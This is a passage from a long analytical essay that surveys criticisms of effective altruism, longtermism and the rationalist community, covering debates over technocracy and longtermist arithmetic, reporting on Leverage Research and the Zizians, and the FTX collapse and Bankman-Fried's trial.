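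The ratings are a fair example of measurability bias, or at least of a preference for measurable work, but they don't show that the groups which lost out would have achieved more. Crary accepts that welfare reforms can lessen many animals' pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming, though she thinks they could equally help it survive. Which of these happens is a question about consequences, so this part of her argument depends on the kind of inquiry she says effective altruists are unfit to carry out.

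Chappell made a related point in response to an essay in which Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen say that effective altruists' metrics cannot capture structural injustice. Chappell answers that people willing to estimate the value of humanity's entire future can surely make a rough estimate of the harm racism does, and that the essay gives no argument to the contrary. This misses part of Crary's position, since she doubts that detached estimates describe the harm at all. But donors still have to choose, and Crary offers no way to decide between two groups of committed, sensitive people who ask for the same grant. An evaluator's spreadsheet, however crude, at least lets the rejected group see the reasons for the decision.

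The hardest trade-offs involve people who are difficult to help. Gabriel worried that maximising welfare would favour literate men in cities over illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside. An Oxfam chief executive made a similar point about schooling in South Sudan, where each place costs far more than in Bangladesh. Chappell replies that if the same money could teach 100 South Sudanese children or 1,000 Bangladeshi ones, choosing the 100 abandons 900 more. This reply is strong if the children are equally badly off, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that the worst-off have a stronger claim. Gabriel's proposal to give extra weight to gains for the worst-off would let a donor count that claim openly.

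A 2024 essay in The New Atlantis restates the worry about detachment in economic terms. Prices work because they gather knowledge scattered among people close to each decision. The pull a person feels towards a neighbour in trouble may work in a similar way, since the person knows the neighbour's situation and is well placed to help. This version of the worry is easier to test than Crary's, but it is also weaker. Local knowledge makes some nearby help better than its calculated value, but whether it makes up for the hundredfold advantage MacAskill claims for a pound spent in a poor country depends on the case.

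### Technocracy

Glen Weyl, an economist who started the RadicalxChange movement for new democratic and market institutions, attacked the same detachment on political grounds. *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) defines technocracy as leaving most policy to experts trained in formal methods, while the public judges only the final results. Weyl names the rationalist community, effective altruism and AI alignment among its more extreme forms, and adds that he grew up intellectually in a technocratic culture.

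Weyl argued that every formal model leaves things out, and that the omissions tend to reflect the limited experience of the people who built it. The more isolated these people are, the longer they take to hear about a mistake. In his view, if the public is allowed to comment only on results, no one corrects the plan until a disaster has happened. His examples include Brasília, designed to look good from above but unpleasant to live in, and the Soviet famine in Ukraine, where Stalin's circle mistook early warnings for enemy propaganda.

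Scott Alexander replied in early 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He pointed out that Robert Moses, the New York planner on Weyl's list, had no formal training in planning, and that Brasília's architect never tested his design by comparing a trial village with a control village. He argued that a definition loose enough to include them would also cover compulsory vaccination and court-ordered school desegregation, which both went well. Alexander also defended relying on rules rather than judgement. An algorithm that divides a state into compact voting districts may be slightly unfair, he argued, but politicians who draw the lines by hand can be as unfair as they like. He cited research on diagnosing psychosis in which a simple statistical rule was more accurate than doctors, and usually remained so when they could see its answer and overrule it.

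A few months before Covid-19, Weyl mocked effective altruists for worrying about unlikely catastrophes, including biological ones. Alexander noted that Open Philanthropy had spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness between 2014 and 2019. Preparing for a pandemic was a good call, and it deserves more credit than a lucky guess because people like Ord had given their reasons in advance. But one success is little evidence of how accurate the movement's other forecasts will be.

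Weyl and Alexander both chose their examples, and neither counted how often expert planning succeeds. Weyl had already allowed for some successes, and Alexander's list doesn't refute Weyl's narrower claim that experts do better when they explain their plans early to the people who will live with them. But the worst disasters Weyl cited required a state's power to seize grain or clear a neighbourhood, which a charity lacks. A charity's power is closer to what Gabriel described, where foreign donors run services outside voters' control and a government then loses the ability, or the wish, to run its own.

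Weyl's response to Alexander, published as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, begins by admitting he had a limited grasp of rationalist views. A rationalist's *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy*, posted on LessWrong, had judged the critique more kindly, calling it "pretty good" for an outsider's. Weyl withdrew part of the critique in October 2021. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) says he had treated rationalists as a stand-in for Silicon Valley, whose unaccountable power was his real worry, and had confused them with effective altruists. He attributes his hostility partly to shame at having once thought as they do.

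He did not withdraw the argument about expertise. He still found many of his substantive criticisms reasonable, and said that his distaste for most rationalist writing had grown. But he had changed his mind about the community's place in the technology industry. He now saw rationalists as one of several groups competing for influence there, and as possible allies in slowing the race to invest in AI. His retraction is therefore good evidence against treating rationalism as the ideology of Silicon Valley, but it doesn't help settle whether rationalists are too cut off from other people.

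### The arithmetic of the far future

Longtermism raises the stakes of all these disputes, because it allows a small group's estimates to outweigh everything else. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100, or 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

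10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

At the $3,400 per life that MacAskill quoted in 2015, saving a hundred million people with mosquito nets would cost $340 billion, even if the price never rose. On this reasoning, any project that achieves the same small gain in safety for less is a better use of the money.

Bostrom also gave a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, for a future with interstellar travel and human minds running on computers. Srinivasan repeats a calculation that assumes this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right and that a project cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. She gives the result as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but the multiplication gives 10³⁰. The conclusion is the same despite an error of ten orders of magnitude, which is a reason to wonder how much it depends on the estimate.

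In 2021 Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been sympathetic to longtermism, attacked it in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, arguing that if tiny changes in risk are worth millions of lives, a believer could justify almost any harm to people alive now. Bostrom had described history's worst wars and epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Nick Beckstead had argued in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may, other things being equal, matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because richer people do more for long-run growth and innovation. Torres later grouped longtermism with six other ideologies under the label "TESCREAL". In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary extended her objections to effective altruism to cover longtermism, which she treated as its outgrowth.

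Longtermists reply that valuing an outcome doesn't mean accepting any means of achieving it. Chappell makes the general point that effective altruists can accept strict limits on harming others and do as much good as possible within them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns against naive calculations that justify harmful acts by their good results. So longtermism does not entail atrocities, but these limits are not part of the calculation of value, and nothing in that calculation would restrain a person who rejected them. Torres's warning was mainly about what such a person might do, and it reached a wider audience after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

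### Thorstad's correction

The philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, questioned whether Bostrom's figure was right. It assumes that humanity will survive for a billion years if it avoids extinction now, but whatever could kill everyone this century might also do so in a later one.

In the simplest model in Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

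V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the future becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r. The gain is f·v, so even removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, the value of one century.

If r is 20%, close to the one-in-six chance Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020), the future is worth 4v, and halving this century's risk to 10% raises that to 4.5v. If r is 2%, the future is worth 49v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5v. The gain in both cases is half the value of a century. A higher risk leaves more for a project to remove but also shortens the future the project protects, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

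Bostrom's world of a billion people produces a billion lives a century. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point reduces it by a fraction f of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the gain is 50 lives instead of Bostrom's 100 million. At $3,400 a life, mosquito nets would save as many for $170,000.

Longtermists can reasonably reply that risk may not stay constant. Ord and others think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period because it has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If risk later falls to 0.1% a century, surviving the present becomes far more valuable.

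| Risk of extinction per century | Value of the future | Value if people halve this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 800v | 900v | 100v |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.1% | about 15.5v | about 17.4v | about 1.9v |

As the last row shows, this reply works only if risk falls a long way, and soon. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, humanity will probably not survive it, and a little extra safety now does much less good. Thorstad examined several reasons to expect such a fall, including settling other planets and growing wiser, and found them too weak. Defenders can answer that AI itself might end the danger permanently if people build it safely. That could be right, but it makes the value of the whole future depend on a forecast about a technology that did not exist when Thorstad wrote.

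None of this weakens the concern that AI might kill people who are alive today. With eight billion people in the world, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. Thorstad's argument does mean that a project's supporters cannot treat a minuscule reduction in risk as overwhelmingly valuable, and have to show that the project makes a noticeable difference.

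### Who should decide

Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They argued that the field depended on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism. Bostrom had defined existential catastrophe to include both extinction and a permanent failure to reach humanity's potential. If that potential means advanced technology and vast numbers of people, a peaceful society that lasted a million years without either would count as a catastrophe, even though many people would call it a success.

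Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the question of what might cause extinction from the question of what the future is for. They saw no reason to give a few philosophers and their donors more say than anyone else on the second question. They also thought wider participation would improve the research, because people from other backgrounds notice different dangers. They worried that believers might support drastic measures, such as mass surveillance, for the sake of a future most people had not chosen. They proposed involving the public through methods such as citizens' assemblies.

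A longtermist can answer that future people have no vote, so a democratic decision may neglect the people with most at stake. This is a real flaw in democracy, but it doesn't follow that longtermists should decide on behalf of future people, who didn't choose them either and can't be asked whether they want what Bostrom wants for them. The case for public involvement is stronger on aims than on technical questions. A citizens' assembly can sensibly discuss how much surveillance to accept for safety, but it will not do better than virologists at estimating how fast a new virus would spread.

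Cremer's account of the paper's publication drew as much attention as its argument. The published text was version 28. Cremer and Kemp had sought out about half of its more than twenty reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Some reviewers improved the paper with careful objections. Others said that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it did not dominate the field, and by Cremer's account these reviewers tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

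Cremer said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. She named no grant that anyone had refused or withdrawn, and some reviewers may have opposed the paper because they thought it was bad. But self-censorship rarely leads to a refused grant, because people who fear losing money never write the criticism that might provoke a refusal. The activists Crary met in Miami described much the same fear in another field. Two accounts are limited evidence, but they suggest that the movement's leaders could not judge how welcome criticism was by how little of it they heard.

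MacAskill replied within days that it pained him to hear how people had discouraged the two of them, and he offered to find money for in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Others in the thread praised his reply. The following year, effective altruists ran a contest for critical essays with $100,000 in prizes. Cremer had also asked them to break up the largest funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and make funding decisions transparent. MacAskill, who was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, did not address those requests in his reply.

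## Reporting on life inside the communities, 2020 to 2025

Cremer's account was about one paper and its reviewers. By then journalists and former members were also describing everyday life in the two communities, including whom people listened to, worked for and lived with. Some of this reporting covered rationalists' readiness to discuss almost any idea with almost anyone. Other reports contained far more serious allegations, of harm inside small groups.

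### The dispute over Slate Star Codex

In June 2020 Scott Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, because Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, planned to print his full name in an article about it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, feared for his safety and his work with patients. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, which is hostile to the newspaper, describes the planned article as largely positive and about how early he had seen the threat of Covid-19. It also concedes that anyone could already find his name through Google. Alexander returned on Substack in January 2021 and published his surname, Siskind.

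Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote about the Slate Star Codex dispute for The New Yorker in July 2020 without printing the blogger's real name. Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the article reasonably fair and thought it mostly criticised an overreaction by some people in Silicon Valley. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* called it probably the best neutral account.

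Metz's article, published in February 2021, connected the blog with neoreaction, a movement around the programmer Curtis Yarvin that wants to replace democracy with rule by something like a king or chief executive. It also said that Alexander had "aligned himself" in one post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who has argued that genes may explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, but that the article implied he shared Murray's views on race.

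His complaint about that passage was fair, but in making it he did not say what he thought about race. His record on neoreaction is clearer. In 2013 he wrote a long summary of its arguments and then a much longer rebuttal. In January 2025 he defended the psychologist Richard Lynn's widely criticised estimates of average IQ in different countries, but he argued that poverty and poor health could explain the low scores and did not endorse a genetic explanation.

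The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, read Metz as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in one sense, because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk. Whether he is right depends on how many readers benefit and how many adopt dangerous beliefs, which neither he nor Metz had measured.

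Other commentators disagreed less than the argument suggested. Newcomer, in *Weekend reading*, agreed with two of the blog's defenders but saw less conflict between their essays and the Times article than they did. Spiers wrote the best-known defence of the newspaper, *My New Band Is*, in which she first listed her own conflicts of interest. She still thought some of the complaints raised legitimate questions about speech.

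### Hearing an argument and endorsing it

Defenders of this openness say that listening to an argument doesn't mean endorsing it. The 2024 survey of Alexander's readers supports them somewhat, since only about 15% chose a label other than liberal, social democratic or libertarian. The typical reader was therefore not a neoreactionary, but a survey of current readers can't show how many people moved to the far right after finding far-right ideas through the blog.

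The defence does not cover Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to spread concern about AI. In January 2023 he published an apology for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, as a student. He wrote in the email that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear the claim. He also wrote that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. This is a poor habit of reasoning, because people who like repugnant conclusions are less likely to check them.

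Bostrom called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, but he left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford investigation had found that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

In June 2024 The Guardian reported on Manifest, a conference about prediction markets held at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by the organisation behind LessWrong. Several speakers had promoted eugenics or genetic explanations of racial differences. One guest, Richard Hanania, had written for white-supremacist websites under a pseudonym and disowned those writings when HuffPost exposed them in 2023. An organiser replied that the conference had invited people for their other work and the controversial guests were a small minority.

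A conference has a limited number of places, so a host who invites someone has judged them worth hearing, even if the host disagrees with them. Some effective altruists also point out that such guests can drive others away. If one speaker says that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, the next person to speak is unlikely to be a woman. Tolerating that speaker for the sake of hearing every argument may therefore reduce the range of arguments the community hears.

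The same openness helped rationalists take pandemics and AI risk seriously when doing so seemed odd. Karnofsky came to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsement because many AI researchers had never considered the arguments about risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to claims about race and intelligence, because geneticists have considered them, and most reject the step from a gap in test scores to a genetic cause.

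### Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published an account of her time there and the psychological harm she said it caused her. Leverage, a research organisation on the edge of the rationalist community, aimed to improve the world by understanding the human mind. Its founder, Geoff Anders, responded with a public letter expressing sympathy for former members who had bad experiences.

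Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025) describes how Leverage worked. Its researchers had a "Connection Theory" of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated might report that they did not love their partner, and then end the relationship to fit the report.

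When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many became convinced that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

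Brennan's interviewees did not put the blame on one leader. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep because her own sessions had given her panic attacks. Other research groups at Leverage stayed fairly normal to the end.

Days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote that she had had some similar experiences around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking. She described secrecy about research, fear of causing a catastrophe, and her own psychotic episode in 2017. Several people who had worked at the two organisations disputed the comparison. Alexander blamed a separate social circle she had belonged to, and later added that the man at its centre disagreed with him.

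Taylor's account is good evidence of what she went through, but weaker evidence of what caused it. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when many people join such communities, so a few cases would occur even if the communities had no effect. Finding out whether the communities contributed would require comparing their rate of cases with the rate among similar people elsewhere.

### Allegations of harassment

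Reporters paid much closer attention to effective altruism after FTX collapsed in November 2022. In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that seven women connected to the movement alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. They said colleagues, housemates, funders and sexual partners were often the same people, so turning a man down could affect a woman's career. A month later Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on similar allegations from women in the rationalist community, along with complaints that others had played the allegations down.

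A board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, resigned that February and acknowledged that one account in TIME was about him. Defenders said that organisers had already banned some of the other accused men from events. They also argued that harassment is common in many workplaces and social circles, and that neither article showed it was more common among EAs or rationalists.

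They were right that a handful of cases cannot establish how common abuse is. But the women's complaint about overlapping roles doesn't depend on that. Reporting abuse is riskier when an employer also provides housing and a social circle, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that little abuse occurs. Similarly, scholars told Cremer that they feared offending funders, so a lack of public criticism from them would be weak evidence that they had few objections.

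### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists and transhumanists. Others named them after the blogger Ziz LaSota, but members reject the name and say they have no leader. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events after staff raised concerns, and in 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against a CFAR retreat. Authorities have since linked the group to six deaths.

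| Deaths | Reported circumstances | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group; California, November 2022 | The landlord Curtis Lind said that tenants stabbed him, and that he then shot two of them | Prosecutors charged two associates with murder, arguing that their attack led to her death |
| Richard and Rita Zajko; Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Someone shot the couple at home | Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, in June 2026 |
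| Curtis Lind; California, January 2025 | Someone stabbed him before he could testify about the 2022 attack | Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder |
| David Maland, a border patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group; Vermont, January 2025 | A gunfight followed a traffic stop | Prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut with Maland's murder |

*Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) quotes a Pennsylvania prosecutor as "very certain" that Michelle Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, though he did not know who else took part. Zajko had denied killing them in a letter to the media the year before. *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that a California judge suspended the case against Suri Dao, one of the two people accused of attacking Lind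 in 2022, over Dao's fitness to stand trial. Dao's lawyer told WHYY that Dao is not guilty (*A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*). The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. In July 2026, the defence argued that agents had tried to detain Youngblut and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" despite knowing that Bauckholt, who was German, had a valid visa, as Elder-Connors (2026) reported in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) describes another filing that month, which questioned the accuracy of law enforcement's accounts. At the case's first hearing in more than a year, on 28 September, the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November, according to *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll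 do it’* (Keays, 2026). LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, and a judge has ordered an evaluation of LaSota's fitness to stand trial.

Brennan attributes the violence to an unusual reading of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Like Roko's argument about a future AI, this reading involves agents who can predict one another. If you are certain to fight back whatever the consequences, anyone who can predict this has no reason to threaten you. Brennan says the Zizians concluded that they should always escalate when threatened, and that they had seriously argued for this for years before any violence.

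Suppose that a person loses 1 by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting it. Always fighting is better than always giving in only if the policy prevents more than 99 of every 100 threats. It might do so against opponents who can read the person's mind. But a landlord asking for rent, or an officer stopping a car, doesn't know about the policy, so it can't deter them. The case for always fighting assumes that other people can predict a person's behavior better than they can in ordinary life.

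Brennan writes that the Zizians have no former members, and that any account of their inner workings is therefore speculative. But one of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest told Rolling Stone that they broke off contact with the group in 2022. Ian Leslie, a writer outside the community, notes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

### Brennan's explanation

Brennan is a rationalist who talked to ten people connected with such groups, some of them Brennan's friends or former partners. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Besides Leverage and the Zizians, Brennan describes Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader has been accused of rape. The leader taught his followers that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives.

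Brennan thinks the Sequences implicitly promise readers that an art of better thinking will solve their problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. This promise appeals especially to people who are ill, poor or cut off from their families, and who are least able to leave a bad group.

Rationalists also praise "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies. Most people who reach a strange conclusion don't act on it, which protects them when they are wrong. Those who do act on it are in more danger, especially if the conclusion came from a leader they trust. Taylor told Brennan that people who distrust ordinary experts often "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

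Isolation then cuts members off from people who might object. Leverage's researchers lived together and dated one another, and the organisation provided their meals and handled their mail. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the saner groups could not check the others. At Black Lotus, when a follower complained about the leader, the leader would consult several other followers and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the dissenter, who therefore heard only support for the leader.

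The belief that humanity may soon die out makes almost any sacrifice look reasonable. Black Lotus's leader persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that any amount of time and money was therefore well spent on him. This argument has the same structure as Pascal's mugging, and following Karnofsky's advice to discount extreme claims more heavily would have protected them.

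Many scholars of abusive groups think these groups control members through threats, lost sleep and isolation, and that beliefs are only an excuse for that control. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs came first. Snyder's case supports their account if the charge is true, since he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog. Still, people who prize acting on their beliefs would probably say that beliefs had driven them, even if exhaustion had affected them more.

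Brennan's most useful evidence comes from comparing groups that had the same ideas. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, also thought the future depended on them. One told Brennan that he got out of bed because the fate of the observable universe required it. But he spent his days learning to program, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity. At Leverage, the people building a cryptocurrency fared better than those who spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. CFAR also taught psychological techniques, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

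So high stakes and shared housing were not the only causes of the harm. The groups that did better had an outside test they could fail, such as whether a program ran. The cause may also run the other way, since people who are already unwell may prefer endless talk about feelings to practical work. Brennan's account explains the cases well, but Brennan chose them after the harm had happened.

### Whether effective altruism is a cult

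Émile Torres has made the much broader claim that effective altruism as a whole is a cult. More recently, Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, applied the word to nearly all of AI safety. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking suggests why such disputes rarely end. He guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults, such as unusual beliefs and a charismatic leader, and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four.

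The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave a stricter test in 1981, with three marks of a cult: a charismatic leader who becomes an object of worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by the leader and an inner circle.

| Group | Leader | Coercive persuasion | Exploitation from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lotus | Yes, by members' accounts | Yes, through control of what dissenters heard | Alleged |
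| Leverage Research | Disputed; interviewees blamed no single person | Yes, in some research groups | Unclear, since members harmed one another |
| Zizians | Authorities say LaSota; members deny it | Possible, through isolation and lost sleep | Unknown |
| Effective altruism as a whole | Several prominent figures, whom members openly criticise | No evidence of it across the movement | Allegations against individuals |

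Black Lotus fits Lifton's definition best. Effective altruism as a whole does not fit it, because most people who give a tenth of their income to charity, or read a forum, live among outsiders and can stop whenever they like. Torres's claim is plausible because of the movement's professional core, where someone who leaves may lose a job, a home and most of their friends at once. The risk of these losses puts pressure on people to conform, but many small professions and religious congregations have similar pressures.

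Even Brennan's narrower claim, that rationalists are especially prone to forming such groups, needs a comparison with other communities. Rationalists formed half a dozen groups in fifteen years, but nobody has counted how many formed among a similar number of yoga students, start-up employees or evangelical Christians. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", because a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention than an ordinary one.

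If 10,000 people took an active part in the rationalist community throughout those fifteen years, that makes 150,000 person-years. At the American homicide rate of about 6 per 100,000 people a year, an average population of that size would have roughly nine killings, more than the six deaths linked to the Zizians. Rationalists are richer and better educated than average, so the expected number for them is lower, perhaps much lower. But the deaths all involve one small group that the community had already shut out, so they are much better evidence about that group than about the thousands of people who read the same blogs.

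## The collapse of FTX and questions of governance, 2022 to 2024

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and within days effective altruism lost one of its two largest sources of money. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also one of the movement's best-known members.

### From earning to give to the Future Fund

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Bankman-Fried went to work at Jane Street Capital. In autumn 2017 he started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Two EA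 donors provided the initial funding. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in cryptocurrency.

The first employees were effective altruists too. Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, as cited in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, says he hired them because cryptocurrency is easy to steal and he needed people he could trust. Shared values may well make employees less likely to steal from their firm, but they do not protect its customers from its owner.

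Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, and in February 2022 its charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser, as Hoffower (2022) reported in Fortune. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022). The largest share, $34 million, went to effective altruism itself, with $30 million for preventing or recovering from biological and other catastrophes and $20 million for AI.

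As an experiment in giving money away quickly, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to pass on to projects they liked. Staff checked their choices for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. The fund did not publish a list of these people, which protected them from lobbying but kept outsiders from seeing who was making the decisions.

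TIME reported that the fund gave more than $160 million in under nine months. About $33 million of that went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. TIME doesn't suggest that he profited personally. But he was advising a fund that supported organisations he helped to lead, and under good governance different people normally hold those roles.

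### The collapse and the trial

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all because Alameda had spent billions of dollars of their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related charities said they had given away $190 million, and that even groups which had already received their money might have to return it.

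A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* puts losses at more than $8 billion for customers, more than $1.7 billion for investors and more than $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried had told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe, while colleagues, on his orders, changed the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts. Prosecutors asked for 40 years in prison and the defence for five to six, according to JURIST's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years prison*. In March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud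 conviction in FTX case* (2026).

### Whether expected value was to blame

Bankman-Fried had spoken openly about his appetite for risk. In a Twitter thread in December 2020 he imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times whatever he staked. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow steadily over many bets, recommends staking about $10,000. He said he would stake about $50,000, because each extra dollar was worth nearly as much to him as the last.

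This makes more sense for a donor than for someone spending money on himself. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, but a thousandth mosquito net may protect a child as well as the first did. Repeated bets are the problem. Suppose someone starts with $1 million and repeatedly bets all his money on a game with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all.

| Rounds | Chance of having any money left | Amount if so | Average over all outcomes |
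|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| 5 | 7.8% | $32 million | $2.5 million |
| 10 | 0.6% | $1.02 billion | $6.2 million |
| 20 | 0.004% | $1.05 trillion | $38 million |

After n rounds of staking everything, the average has grown by a factor of 1.2ⁿ, but the chance of having avoided ruin is only 0.6ⁿ, which approaches zero. A person who cares only about the average should keep playing, even though only about one player in 27,000 has any money left after 20 rounds. Someone who follows the Kelly criterion stakes a fifth of their money each time and, with the expected 12 wins and 8 losses in 20 rounds, ends up with about $1.5 million.

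In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a version of this game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing, provided the new worlds did not affect one another.

Careful use of expected value would not, in practice, have led Bankman-Fried to risk everything. A small donor can assume that others will fund what they cannot, so twice the money does roughly twice the good. The Future Fund was large enough to run out of the best projects and have to fund worse ones, so doubling its money would less than double the good it did. Losing everything would also wreck projects it had already started. Customers, who had never agreed to the bets, also bore the losses.

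Willingness to take risks doesn't by itself explain theft. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in utilitarianism, because only the total good mattered. She was cooperating with prosecutors and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he had said in public about risk. *Judge Sentences FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 Years in Prison* reports Judge Lewis Kaplan's remark at sentencing that Bankman-Fried had weighed how bad it would be to get caught, and how likely, against what he would gain by getting away with it.

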